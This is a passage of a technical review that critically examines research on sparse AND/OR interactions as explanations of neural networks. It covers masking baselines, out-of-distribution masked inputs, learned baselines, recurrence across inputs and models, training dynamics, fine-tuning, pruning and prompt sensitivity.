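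Incomplete masking can raise or lower the number of salient interactions. Suppose that a score is the product of ten variables, each equal to 1. With a baseline of 0, there is one interaction, of size 1. With a baseline of 0.1, masking leaves a tenth of each value in place. The ten-variable interaction shrinks to 0.35, and ten nine-variable interactions appear, each of size 0.04. All eleven exceed the salience threshold of 2 per cent of the gap between the complete and fully masked outputs. With a baseline of 0.5, there are 1,023 interactions, each of size 0.001, and none is salient.

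### Words that always stay visible

In their 2024 proof paper, Ren and colleagues built prompts of at least 30 words from Wikipedia passages and masked only ten selected words in each, so at least 20 words remained even in the "fully masked" version.

Keeping a word visible folds its interactions into those of the other words. If B is the set of variables that always stay visible, the AND effect that the experiment measures for a set S is

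I_measured(S) = Σ_{L⊆B} I(S ∪ L)

where the effects on the right are those one would get by masking every word. With 20 background words, each measured effect is a sum of more than a million effects from the complete sentence. In "Take it easy", keeping "it" visible turns the third-order effect of the idiom into a second-order effect of "take" and "easy".

So this design makes interactions look simpler than they are in the whole sentence. Masking all 30 words could reveal more nonzero AND effects but never fewer, because each nonzero measured effect requires at least one nonzero effect in the whole sentence, and no effect in the whole sentence contributes to two measured ones. The number of salient effects is less predictable, because many effects below the threshold can add up to a measured effect above it.

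The choice of the ten words matters too. Ren and colleagues excluded stop words, the common function words listed in a standard language-processing library. That list includes "not", "no" and "but", so negation is always part of the background. "Not good" is a standard example of two words whose joint meaning differs from the sum of their separate meanings, but the experiment could only measure the effect of "good" when "not" was already visible.

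In the August 2026 synthesis, Zhang and colleagues selected meaningful phrases by hand and treated each as one variable. Chen and colleagues use "raining cats and dogs" as an example of an interaction among four words. If the experimenter makes the whole idiom one variable, that interaction becomes a first-order effect, and the list no longer shows that the network combined the four words. As with background words, merging words can't increase the number of nonzero AND effects.

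Sparsity is still a nontrivial result, because a network could respond so erratically to ten hand-picked phrases that no short list of interactions would match its outputs. But the measured number of interactions only describes how the network combines those ten phrases while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. The number for the whole prompt could be much larger.

### Masking images and shapes

For photographs, Zhang and colleagues mask part of an early layer's feature map, the grid of numbers the network computes from the image, rather than the pixels. Their ten blocks cover only about 32 per cent of the map in the ResNet classifiers and 39 per cent in VGG-16.

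Selecting the ten most active blocks probably raises the count compared with a random selection, since blocks of plain background would often have no effect. Keeping the other 15 blocks visible probably weakens the effect of masking, because the network still receives other parts of the object. It is less clear whether this reduces the number of salient interactions, because the salience threshold also falls when masking has less effect.

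Masking in a feature map avoids pasting sharp-edged patches onto the photograph, but it doesn't remove all the information from the masked region. In ResNet-18, each position in the map depends on a window of 43 by 43 pixels, and each block spans about 40 by 40 pixels. Features just outside a masked block therefore still contain information from well inside it. This leakage could break up an interaction, as a baseline of 0.1 does in the ten-variable product.

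For shapes and some images, the variables are parts that people marked by hand, such as the seat of a motorbike. A cut through a headlight might create two variables that matter only together, so sensible parts may well give shorter lists of interactions than arbitrary ones. But they don't seem to be necessary for sparsity, since the lists were still short in the photograph experiments, which divided the feature map into a regular grid that ignored object boundaries.

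Moving masked points to the centre of a shape suits PointNet, the classifier in the 2026 study. PointNet computes features for each point separately and then keeps only the largest value of each feature over all points. A thousand points at the centre therefore have the same effect as one, so masking a motorbike's wheel comes close to deleting it, leaving only the effect of one extra point at the motorbike's centre.

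### Selecting sentences by how much masking matters

The 2024 study kept only sentences where masking had a large enough effect. The odds of the prediction had to be at least 2.7, 7.4 or 20 times as high with the ten selected words present as with them masked, depending on the model.

Whether a sentence passes this rule depends on the masking method as well as on the sentence. If the background words are enough to predict the next word, masking the other ten has little effect and the sentence is excluded. Changing the baseline embedding or the choice of ten words would change which sentences pass.

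The rule also makes one of the theorem's assumptions, monotonicity, easier to satisfy. Part of monotonicity is that the complete sentence must score at least as high as the fully masked one, and the rule removes every sentence that fails this requirement. The 2024 study therefore found its high share of monotonic sentences among those that already met part of the condition, and the share in unfiltered text could be lower.

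Ren and colleagues excluded cases where the model predicted a stop word, to keep its inference meaningful. Predicting "the" or "of" often depends on grammar and on nearby function words, which this experiment never masks. The filter may therefore have removed cases in which the ten content words had little effect on the prediction. Because of the filter, the counts also provide little evidence about how language models handle grammar.

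### A check on patch size

Ren and colleagues tested one of these choices, the size of the image parts used as input variables. For a network that recognises the digit 3, they first marked parts of handwritten digits measuring 3 by 3 pixels, then enlarged them to 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels and extracted the interactions again. They ranked the effects by strength, and the curves for all three sizes fell steeply and then stayed near zero.

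Masking ten parts of the smallest size removes at most 11 per cent of a digit image, while masking ten of the largest could remove up to 63 per cent. Sparsity in this network therefore doesn't depend on masking only tiny spots.

However, the check didn't increase the number of variables along with their size, compare baselines, or place the parts at random. It also compared the shapes of the strength curves, with each effect divided by the strongest one, so it doesn't show whether the same sets of parts interacted at all three sizes.

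Ren and colleagues introduce the experiment with the broader claim that their proof is "agnostic to the selection of input variables". The algebra works for any choice of variables, but the assumptions about average outputs have to hold for the variables chosen.

### Masked inputs may be unlike anything in training

Of the 1,024 masked and unmasked versions of a ten-variable input, only one is a natural sentence or photograph. The experimenter creates the other 1,023 by masking variables, and 968 of them have at least three variables masked. If the network was not trained on such inputs, its outputs may reflect how it responds to the masks more than how it normally combines words or patches. This is called the out-of-distribution objection, because the masked inputs fall outside the distribution of the training inputs.

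*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines the choice of baseline for path attribution methods, which use a network's gradients to assign credit to parts of an input. It discusses several baselines and the assumptions behind each, and connects the choice to what it means for a feature to be missing. The same question applies to interactions, because calculating them requires the network's output for every combination of missing variables.

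A network can react to strange inputs in a very simple way rather than erratically, so short lists of interactions are not necessarily reassuring. Suppose a network gives the same default score whenever more than two of ten patches are masked. All AND effects of orders one to seven are then zero, which leaves at most 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 interactions, however complicated the network's behaviour on the other inputs. That is within the range of counts the group reports for real networks.

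Real networks don't seem to collapse like this. The interactions in this example are all of order eight or higher, but the group finds mostly low-order interactions in language models. The 2024 tests also suggest that these models typically keep at least a third of their average output when half of the ten words are masked.

A milder version of the problem is harder to rule out. Masking several phrases in a sentence destroys much of its grammar, and a language model might then rely on individual keywords that it would otherwise process in context. First- and second-order interactions would easily describe its outputs, but they would partly reflect how the model processes masked text.

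The objection is probably stronger for some kinds of network than for others. Partly hidden objects are common in photographs, and scans of three-dimensional objects often have missing points. BERT learned by filling in masked words, though its training normally selected only about 15 per cent of the words in a text. For a model that predicts the next word, such as Qwen2.5, training is much less likely to have included inputs in which the same unfamiliar vector replaces several phrases. Zhang and colleagues describe their baseline embedding as a "no-information state", but the model may still process that vector as if it carried information.

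The choice of baseline embedding could matter most for high-order interactions. Chen and colleagues, citing their group's earlier work, warn that small noise in the input variables can make the method extract entirely different high-order interactions. If so, a slightly different baseline embedding might also change them, while leaving the strongest effects of single words and pairs largely intact.

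Researchers could test whether the interactions are sparse because masked inputs are unfamiliar to the network. They could train a copy of the network on both masked and complete inputs, then extract the interactions from the original and the copy. If both lists were short and mostly agreed, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation for the sparsity. If the lists differed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the extra training could also have changed how the network combines its inputs.

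### Plausible replacements have their own problem

Another way to keep masked inputs realistic is to replace the missing parts with plausible ones. The experimenter draws many replacements that fit the visible parts, runs the network on each completed input and averages the outputs. Ren and colleagues call this method conditional masking and include it in their paper on absence states.

The averages depend on the data as well as on the network. Suppose that two variables, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, always have the same value, and that a network's score is the value of the first. With a baseline of 0, the input (1, 1) has a single effect of 1, which belongs to the first variable. With plausible replacements, either variable determines the other, so the average score is 0.5 when both are missing and 1 when at least one is visible. The result is an OR interaction of 0.5 between the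 two. The network never uses the second variable, so this interaction comes from the correlation in the data.

No replacement method is neutral. A fixed baseline may show how the network reacts to unnatural inputs. With plausible replacements, the results depend on which inputs are common as well as on the network's behaviour. Plausible replacements also require a second model to generate them and many runs of the network for each masked sample.

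Ren and colleagues compared masking methods on 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They divided each image into an 8-by-8 grid, masked random squares and added up the absolute interaction effects in the result. They then subtracted the total for white noise and divided by the total for the original image. A low ratio means that masking removed most interactions without creating many new ones:

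| Masking method | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Plausible replacements | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baselines | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Among the methods without learned baselines, masking with average values did best on the digits and worst on the photographs. A baseline of zero, which the group has used for digits elsewhere, gave the masked digits a larger total interaction strength than the originals, even after the subtraction. The ratio shows that the choice of baseline can change this total several times over. But it combines leftover effects with new ones, so we can't tell from it whether a method failed because it removed too little or because the masks created new patterns.

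### Baselines chosen to make interactions few

The learned baselines in the last row are the group's own solution. Ren and colleagues define the best baseline values as those that minimise the number of salient interactions, summed over inputs. Searching for these values directly takes too much computation, so they minimise low-order effects instead. They reason that an incorrect baseline breaks a high-order interaction into many lower-order ones, so a baseline that weakens the low-order effects should be closer to the correct one.

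They accept that a baseline may look strange to a person. They judge it by whether it removes the masked variable's interactions without triggering new ones, and they argue that an odd-looking value need not trigger any, because different networks respond to different things. This is a reasonable reply to objections based only on appearance. But their test uses the interactions to judge the masking method, and the interactions depend on that method. A baseline that made the network unresponsive would also pass, because few interactions would be left.

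For a single input, minimising the number of interactions also has a useless solution, which is to set the baseline equal to the input. This leaves no interactions, as in the last row of the first table. Using the same baseline for many different inputs prevents this, but Ren and colleagues also allow each sample to have its own baseline.

This makes one of Ren and colleagues' experiments hard to interpret. They took images that had been altered slightly to fool a network, used them as the initial baselines, and let the method adjust them. The distance to the original image fell from 2.33 to 0.43 for LeNet, a small digit classifier, but only from 1.19 to 1.11 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They take this as evidence that their method removes abnormal patterns and recovers the originals. However, if the loss measured interactions on the original image, moving the baseline towards that image would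 reduce those interactions anyway.

They again rely mainly on Occam's razor to argue for preferring few interactions. They support the argument with tests on functions whose correct baselines they consider known. On 100 such functions, the method found the correct baseline for about 98 per cent of the variables, whether it started from 0, 0.5 or 1. On a set of functions from earlier research, it did so for about 87 to 92 per cent.

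The search procedure does well here, but the correct answers already assume the principle. One function in the paper is 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃(x₄ − 1), where every variable is 0 or 1. Ren and colleagues say x₄ is absent when it equals 1, because the function then has two interactions. They note that one could also write the function as 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃x₄ − 1.5x₃, which treats 0 as absence and has three interactions. Both formulas give the same output for every input, so the function's behaviour doesn't make the first one correct.

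The choice still affects the explanation. When all four variables equal 1, the first reading gives x₃ and x₄ no credit, while the second gives them Shapley values of −0.75 and 0.75, respectively. Occam's razor is a sensible way to choose between the readings, but it is a rule for writing explanations, and an experiment that uses it to define the right answers can't also confirm it.

Another check used white noise. In one comparison, the average interaction strength was 5.53 for an ordinary image and 0.23 for noise. This supports the idea that inputs without recognisable content trigger weak interactions, but it doesn't show that whichever baseline triggers the fewest interactions must represent missing information.

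The best baseline need not be unique either. Ren and colleagues give a function in which one variable has two equally good values, 0.5 and −0.5, because each switches off a different product. In their experiments on tables of personal data, searches that started from zero and from the average reached similar values, with a few exceptions. The choice is therefore fairly stable in practice, but a variable that is in several interactions may have no single value that removes them all.

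Learned baselines are also hard to reconcile with the group's later theory. The 2024 theorem requires interactions above some order to be zero, and the later papers describe low-order interactions as more typical of good training. Yet the method for learning baselines weakens low-order interactions, on the grounds that they may be fragments of high-order ones. If that reasoning is right, a list dominated by single words and pairs could indicate incomplete masking. Extracting interactions from the same inputs with ordinary and learned baselines, and comparing their orders, would show how much of the low-order pattern depends on the choice of baseline.

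Sparsity measured with a learned baseline is not independent evidence that networks are sparse, because the researchers chose the baseline to produce sparsity. The size of the bias depends on how many numbers in the baseline they could adjust. For a table with ten columns, a shared baseline has only ten numbers, and adjusting them could hardly make thousands of unrelated effects vanish across many inputs. An embedding in a language model has hundreds or thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room to find a baseline that makes effects vanish. Choosing the baseline on one group of inputs and counting interactions on another would remove most of the bias.

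The group also found sparse interactions without learned baselines. Zhang and colleagues masked parts of a motorbike by moving them to its centre, a fixed rule that nobody tuned to reduce the number of salient interactions, and still found few salient ones among the 1,022 possible AND and OR effects.

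## Do the same interactions recur, and do they predict how a network behaves?

Interactions among one or two variables often recur across inputs of the same category and across networks trained for the same task, while interactions among many variables recur less. Part of this difference arises because there are fewer small sets of variables than larger ones. Ten variables form ten single-variable sets but 252 sets of five, so even two unrelated lists of interactions will overlap more among the smaller sets. The Shanghai group has also linked interactions to overfitting, fine-tuning and pruning. These studies describe what happens to the interactions when a network changes, but mostly don't show that interactions predict its behaviour better than simpler measures do.

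### Recurrence across inputs

If a network has learned a general rule, such as recognising a motorbike by its wheels and handlebars, the same interaction should appear on many motorbikes. Li and Zhang tested this in 2023 and reported that the interactions of well-trained networks usually transfer, meaning that those salient on one input are often salient on others. They also found that the interactions are discriminative, meaning that the same interaction consistently pushes different inputs towards the same category.

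Both results need a comparison with chance. Suppose consistency is the share of inputs on which an interaction has its more common sign. If an interaction appears on five inputs with random signs, that share averages 69 per cent, not 50, because the more common sign always appears on at least three of the five.

In Li and Zhang's experiment with random labels, interactions recurred less often even though the inputs had the same variables. Recurrence therefore depends on what a network has learned as well as on the number of possible sets of variables.

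In the August 2026 synthesis, Zhang and colleagues measured recurrence for two networks. The first, a ResNet-50, recognises whether a person in a photograph is wearing eyeglasses, and they tested it on 50 faces with eyeglasses from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They tested the second, PointNet, on 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D shapes. They marked nine parts on each face and motorbike, such as the left eye or the seat.

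For each network, they counted how many inputs each interaction was salient on and put the 100 most frequent in a dictionary. On average, the dictionary contained 83.0 per cent of an input's salient interactions for the faces and 68.7 per cent for the motorbikes.

### What would a dictionary cover by chance?

Nine parts can form 1,013 distinct AND and OR interactions, because an AND and an OR of a single part are the same. A dictionary of 100 randomly chosen interactions would contain about 10 per cent of an input's list.

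However, Zhang and colleagues chose the most frequent interactions and describe no separate set of inputs for testing the dictionary, which raises the coverage expected by chance. If each face had 20 salient interactions scattered at random among the 1,013, some would recur by coincidence, and the 100 most frequent would cover about 30 per cent of the average face's salient interactions. For 100 motorbikes with 20 interactions each, the figure would be about 24 per cent. Coincidence therefore can't account for coverage of 83.0 and 68.7 per cent.

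A preference for low-order interactions might explain the recurrence. Nine parts form 9 single-part sets and 36 pairs. Each pair has an AND term and an OR term, so there are 9 + 2 × 36 = 81 distinct terms of the first and second order. A dictionary of 100 interactions could hold all 81 and 19 larger ones. If 70 per cent of a motorbike's salient interactions involved one or two parts, those 81 terms would cover that 70 per cent, even if every motorbike used different pairs.

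The result could therefore mean that the networks use the same combinations of parts on different inputs, or only that most of their interactions are small. Testing a shorter dictionary would better distinguish these possibilities. If 20 interactions covered most of the average list, particular combinations would have to recur. Zhang and colleagues plot coverage against dictionary size, but in the text they give numbers only for a dictionary of 100. They could also compare their dictionary with the fixed list of 81 terms, or build it from half the inputs and test it on the other half.

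Both tests also use inputs whose parts can be matched from one input to the next. Every face has a left eye and a nose, so an interaction between the two can recur across faces. But an interaction between two words can recur only in sentences that contain both, and a block in the corner of one photograph has no natural counterpart in another. The 2026 figures measure how often interactions recur after people have matched the parts by hand, which is easier for motorbikes than for arbitrary text.

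### Recurrence across networks

Two networks can also be compared on the same input, which avoids the problem of matching parts. But the fitting procedure might still give two similar networks different lists, a problem that the joint method of Chen and colleagues reduces by minimising

Σ_S max_i |I_and,i(S)| + Σ_S max_i |I_or,i(S)| + α · Σ_i Σ_S (|I_and,i(S)| + |I_or,i(S)|)

where i runs over the networks. The first two sums are the main penalty, on the strongest effect for each set, and the last is the weaker penalty on all effects, with a weight α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, two networks that each have one AND effect of size 1 cost 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 if the effects are on the same set, and 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 if they are on different sets.

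This discount can change the description of a network even when the network's outputs stay the same. Suppose network A gives a score of 0 when two words are both masked, 1 when only one is visible and 2 when both are. Network B gives 1 whenever at least one of the words is visible, and network C gives 1 whenever the first word is. When A's interactions are extracted together with B's, A has an OR effect and an AND effect on the pair, and shares the OR effect with B. When they are extracted together with C's, A has a separate effect for each word, and shares the first word's effect with C.

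Chen and colleagues applied the method to three pairs of networks: two sizes of BERT, which classified film reviews; LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, which predicted the next word; and ResNet-20 and VGG-16, which distinguished images of the digit 3 from other digits. In each pair, they measured the share of one network's strongest interactions that were also among the other's. The joint method found more shared interactions than separate extraction did, but its lists were slightly longer. Low-order interactions were more likely to be shared.

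Chen and colleagues infer that a task probably has a set of "ultimate interactions" to which good networks converge, because they found similar interactions in two image classifiers with very different architectures. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a method that favors interactions that the two networks share. They could test it by pairing a trained network with an untrained one, or with one trained for a different task. If the method also found many shared interactions in those pairs, the overlap between good networks would be weak evidence of convergence.

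Two networks with nearly the same outputs on all 1,024 masked samples can have nearly the same lists of interactions. It would also help to measure the similarity of their outputs by correlation, which is simpler and requires no choice between AND and OR terms. The interactions would then break that similarity down by order.

### Two pairs of language models

For the 2026 synthesis, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen-14B. The two models in each pair received the same prompt, and the score was the log odds of a token that both ranked most probable. The researchers counted an AND interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign.

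In both pairs, first- and second-order interactions had the highest proportion of shared effects. Interactions of orders eight to ten were so rare that Zhang and colleagues drew no strong conclusions from them. They describe the overall pattern as a convergence of representations across networks.

Some of the agreement arises because the comparison includes only tokens that both models predict. The decline with order would also be likely if the models had nothing in common. Suppose two models each have salient effects for eight of the ten single words and for five of the 252 sets of five words, all chosen at random. On average, 80 per cent of the first model's single-word interactions would also be salient in the second, but only 2 per cent of its fifth-order interactions would be. Requiring the same sign would lower both figures.

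A high proportion of shared interactions at order one is weak evidence of convergence, while even a modest proportion at order five could be strong evidence. To show convergence, researchers would have to compare the proportion at each order with the level expected by chance at that order, using the same extraction method. Zhang and colleagues don't report chance levels in the main text or methods.

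### A second network as the reference

To test whether individual interactions generalise to new data, Zhang and colleagues split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 categories, into two equal halves. They trained one VGG-16 network on the first half and another on the second half, which they treated as the test set. An interaction of the first network counts as generalisable if it is also salient in the second network and has the same sign there.

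After 256 epochs (passes through the training data), more than 70 per cent of the first network's first-order effects were generalisable by this definition, compared with 32.75 per cent at order six. Across all orders, 42.7 per cent of positive effects, which favour the correct category, and 31.6 per cent of negative effects were generalisable. After eight epochs, most of the interaction strength was already in the first and second orders.

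How much of this agreement could be chance again depends on the number of possible sets. If the experiment used ten image blocks, as the group's other photograph experiments did, each network could easily have salient effects for most single blocks, so much of the first-order agreement could be chance. Ten blocks form 210 sets of six, of which probably only a few are salient, so agreement on 32.75 per cent of the sixth-order strength would be far above chance, unless the joint extraction produced it. The result shows that complex interactions are less reproducible than simple ones, but it may be the best evidence in the synthesis that some complex interactions are real regularities.

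The signs alone could explain the difference between positive and negative effects. If 57 per cent of the second network's effects were positive and their signs were unrelated to those in the first network, a positive effect would be matched with an effect of the same sign about 1.35 times as often as a negative one, which is the ratio of 42.7 to 31.6.

Zhang and colleagues argue that every interaction in the second network generalises to the test data, because the network learned from those data. But a network can overfit the second half, so its interactions may include some that wouldn't help with a third set of images. An interaction missing from the second network also need not be a product of overfitting, because training starts from random parameters and two networks trained on identical images might have different interactions too. Training a third network on the first half with a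 different random start would show how much of the disagreement comes from the data. If that network also shared only about a third of the sixth-order effects with the first, the test would mainly measure the randomness of training.

The group has also used a more direct test that needs only one network. Cheng and colleagues average each interaction's effect over the training inputs and over the test inputs, keeping positive and negative parts separate. They then compare the two averages for each interaction and divide the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones, which gives 1 if the two sets of averages are identical. This ratio was lower for high-order interactions. But a high-order interaction that appears on only a few inputs has an unstable average, so even two halves of the training set would look somewhat different. The similarity between those halves would be the natural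 baseline for the similarity between training and test data.

Neither test measures whether the interactions predict which images a network classifies correctly. If generalisable interactions explain a network's performance, the images it classifies correctly should be those whose scores depend mostly on such interactions. Zhang and colleagues could check this prediction with the two networks they already have.

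### How interactions change during training

The group finds that the orders of a network's interactions change in two phases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, examined image classifiers, BERT models and a classifier of 3D shapes at different stages of training. Before training, most interaction strength was at medium orders. It moved to low orders in the first phase and gradually back towards higher orders in the second, the same pattern Cheng and colleagues later reported. The second phase began at about the time the gap between training and test loss started to grow, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

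In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found the same two phases when they trained a VGG-16 network on Tiny-ImageNet and followed its interactions on 200 images, one from each category.

Interaction strength is initially concentrated at medium orders mostly because there are more sets of those sizes. If random parameters give every interaction a similar typical strength, the total strength at each order is proportional to the number of sets of that size. With ten variables, that number rises from 10 at order one to 252 at order five, then falls to 1 at order ten. Cheng and colleagues use this binomial curve, which they call spindle-shaped, as their model of non-generalisable interactions.

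Cheng and colleagues tested their model by adding random noise to the parameters of trained networks and, separately, by altering images slightly to mislead the networks. In both cases, the changes in the interactions followed a spindle shape and grew with the size of the disturbance. This shows that disturbances produce a spindle, but not that every spindle-shaped group of interactions is noise. Cheng and colleagues accept that their model can't be used to determine whether a particular interaction generalises.

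The two-phase curves also show relative strengths. At each stage of training, the researchers divide each order's strength by the average over all orders, because the outputs grow during training. High-order interactions can therefore appear to grow when low-order ones shrink.

### A theory of the second phase

Ren and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why networks learn simple interactions first. They start from the interactions of the fully trained network and treat the earlier stages of training as learning those interactions under noise.

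Let w*_T be the final effect of the AND interaction on a set T, and w_T its effect at an earlier stage. Each interaction has a trigger, which is 1 if all the variables in T are visible and 0 otherwise. Without noise, choosing the effects that best reproduce the final outputs on all masked samples would give w_T = w*_T for every set. Ren and colleagues add random noise to each trigger, with a variance of 2^|T|σ². Averaging the squared error over this noise adds the penalty

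Σ_T 2^|T| σ² w_T²

to the quantity that the network minimises. Each additional variable in a set doubles the penalty on its effect, so noise suppresses large sets most. As training continues, σ² falls and the larger interactions can emerge. When σ² reaches zero, the solution is the final network.

The simplest case shows how strong this suppression is. Suppose the final network has a single interaction, among k variables, and all other effects stay at zero. All k variables are visible in a fraction 2^(−k) of the masked samples, so the best effect minimises

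2^(−k)(w* − w)² + 2^k σ² w²

which gives w = w*/(1 + 4^k σ²). With σ² = 0.01, the network would have learned 96 per cent of a first-order effect, 61 per cent of a third-order effect and 9 per cent of a fifth-order effect. When σ² has fallen to 0.0001, it would have learned 91 per cent of the fifth-order effect but only 13 per cent of an eighth-order one. Complex interactions are at a double disadvantage because they appear in fewer masked samples and their triggers are noisier.

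The general solution covers all sets at once. Ren and colleagues state that the weight of low-order interactions relative to high-order ones falls steadily as σ² decreases. The explanation of the second phase depends on this claim, which they support with calculations for several numbers of variables.

The theory rests on several simplifications:

- Training aims directly at the interactions of the final network, including any it has overfitted.
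- The noise in the parameters shrinks steadily during training.
- The noise in different triggers is independent, although interactions calculated from the same outputs would normally have related errors.
- The noise variance doubles with each additional variable and doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

The theory explains less about the first phase. Ren and colleagues describe this phase as the removal of the random initial interactions until the network reaches the solution for a high noise level, but they don't derive how the network gets there.

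To test the theory, they compared the distribution of interaction strength over orders that it predicts with the distribution measured at several stages of training, and found a close match. But they took the final interactions from the trained network rather than predicting them, and at each stage they chose the σ² that gave the best match.

Matching the whole distribution with one number is still informative. However, any penalty that grows quickly enough with order would also make simple interactions appear first, and the main text doesn't compare the doubling rule with other rules. The theory also doesn't predict when the second phase will begin, because it doesn't specify how fast σ² falls. A stronger test would set the decline of σ² using one network and then use it to predict the course of training for another.

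Practitioners can already detect overfitting from the gap between training and test loss, which takes much less computation to measure than interactions do. Interactions would be more useful if they could detect overfitting without test data, or identify the inputs on which it occurs. This is plausible because the second phase coincides with the growing gap, but to show it, researchers would have to predict the gap from the interactions alone.

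### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Researchers disagree about how much it helps large models. In their 2026 fine-tuning paper, Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the mixed results by tracking the interactions in models with three to eight billion parameters as they fine-tuned them on emotion labels, legal data or general instructions.

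They sorted the interactions into three groups. Preserved interactions were present before fine-tuning and at every later step they checked, removed interactions had disappeared, and emerged interactions were all the others present at a given step. Most of the removed interactions disappeared within about 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions were mostly of high order, their positive and negative effects almost cancelled out, and hardly any also appeared in a second language model. In most cases, more than half of the preserved interactions, measured by strength, also appeared in the second model. Later in fine-tuning, many new high-order interactions emerged. Their effects also largely cancelled out, and they seldom appeared in the second model.

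Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, that it does so very quickly, and that continuing for longer mostly causes overfitting.

However, these definitions overcount new interactions. An interaction that falls below the salience threshold permanently leaves the preserved group. If it returns later, the definitions count it as emerged, even though the model had it before fine-tuning. Interactions with strengths near the threshold will cross it repeatedly, so the emerged group can grow even when the model learns nothing new. Comparing each step only with the original model would avoid this.

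The paper also treats cancellation as a sign of noise, but it isn't always one. Suppose two words each add 1 to the score and have a joint effect of −2. Their total contribution to the complete sentence is zero, but masking either word raises the score by 1. This pattern is regular, and it would matter if someone edited the sentence.

A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues adds little evidence that preserved interactions drive the model's predictions, because it largely repeats the finding about cancellation, measured as loss. They added up the effects in each group, treated the sum as the log odds of the correct token, and calculated the loss on test examples. Preserved interactions gave a lower loss than removed ones. Effects that cancel add up to log odds of about 0, which means a probability of 50 per cent and a loss of about 0.69. Preserved effects that add up to 3 would give a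 probability of 95 per cent and a loss of about 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues propose using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning. The usual method is to stop when the loss on held-out examples is lowest. They report that new interactions emerge as the gap between training and test loss grows, which suggests that the two methods might often agree. But their main text doesn't compare models stopped by each method. Without that comparison, there is no reason to prefer tracking interactions, which takes many masked runs per prompt, over measuring held-out loss, which takes a single run.

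### Pruning

Pruning deletes some of a network's parameters to make it smaller. In a September 2026 study, Li and colleagues gradually pruned two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, removing up to 50.2 per cent of ResNet-56's parameters and 99.2 per cent of VGG-19's. At first, pruning mainly removed interactions of order four and above, and accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell noticeably once pruning began removing interactions of orders one to three. They found the same difference between parts of a network that could be pruned safely and parts that could not.

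Interactions must have some connection to accuracy, because a network's score on a complete image includes every interaction effect. About half of the high-order effects that pruning removed were positive and half were negative, so removing them together would hardly change the score. It took experiments to show that the cancelling effects are mostly high-order and that pruning removes them first.

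The explanation comes after the fact, though, because the researchers identify a network's sensitive parts by pruning them and measuring the loss of accuracy. To make a prediction, they would have to use the interactions to identify which parts are safe to prune before measuring accuracy. They could then compare those predictions with ones from a simpler measure, such as the average drop in the log odds of the correct category when they remove a small portion of each part.

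### Changing the format of a prompt

Language models sometimes change their answers when only the formatting of a question changes. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tests whether the interactions change too. The study comes from Tongji University, not Zhang's laboratory, but its corresponding author, Wen Shen, co-wrote the 2024 sparsity proof. It applies that laboratory's method to a new problem rather than repeating an earlier measurement.

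The researchers gave 50 openly available language models multiple-choice questions in five formats, which differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They treated the words of the question and the options as variables and kept the words of the format visible. In a question asking which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" barely changed the effect of "lay, eggs" (0.62 and 0.61) but reduced the effect of "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06.

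To measure such changes, they rescale the effects in each list by strength. For each interaction that is salient in at least one of two formats, they divide the difference between its two effects by the average of their absolute values. They then average the results over interactions, formats and questions. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every effect reverses its sign. Across the 50 models, the score ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. An effect that kept its sign but became 4.5 times as strong would score about 1.27, so even the most stable model's interactions changed a great deal.

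When the format change altered a model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign, as one would expect from two unrelated lists with random signs. Only 2.7 to 6.8 per cent kept both their sign and a similar strength. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that salient interactions are stable rules a network applies whenever the same words appear. But some of the instability may come from the measurement. Chen and colleagues found in repeated runs on BERT that the fitting procedure can produce different lists of interactions for the same outputs. The score also gives an interaction that barely passes the threshold as much weight as the strongest one. Repeating the extraction for a single format would show how large the score is when the prompt doesn't change. Using only AND interactions would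 remove the freedom in the fit.

The study found that interactions were more stable in models that were fine-tuned on instructions, had more parameters, or used all their parameters for every input, and when the prompt included examples. The first example usually made a larger difference than later ones. All four factors mainly stabilised low-order interactions, while high-order ones remained unstable. The researchers find this surprising because low-order interactions were already the most stable. Small irregularities in the outputs may explain the result, since they grow with order and could dominate the high-order effects, hiding any improvement.

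This study also comes closest to comparing the score with a simpler measure, answer consistency. The score was lower for models that more often gave the same answer in every format. The researchers use this agreement to validate their score, and argue that it also reveals hidden instability when the answers don't change. The ranking of models hardly depended on the salience threshold, and the main findings held for open-ended questions and paraphrased instructions.

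Researchers could test that claim by calculating the score from four formats, using only questions that a model answers the same way in all four, and then checking whether it predicts which answers change in the fifth. The obvious baseline is the variation in the log odds of the model's answer across the same four formats, which takes one run per format and no masking.

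## In what sense are the interactions symbolic and encoded by the network?

Researchers calculate interactions from a network's outputs alone. Two networks that give the same outputs on every masked sample therefore have the same AND interactions, even if they work differently inside. The claim that a network encodes a few interactions can be read in two ways. The functional reading is that the network's outputs under masking have a short description. The mechanistic reading is that some part of the network detects each listed combination of variables and adds its effect to the score. Nearly all the group's measurements concern the functional reading.

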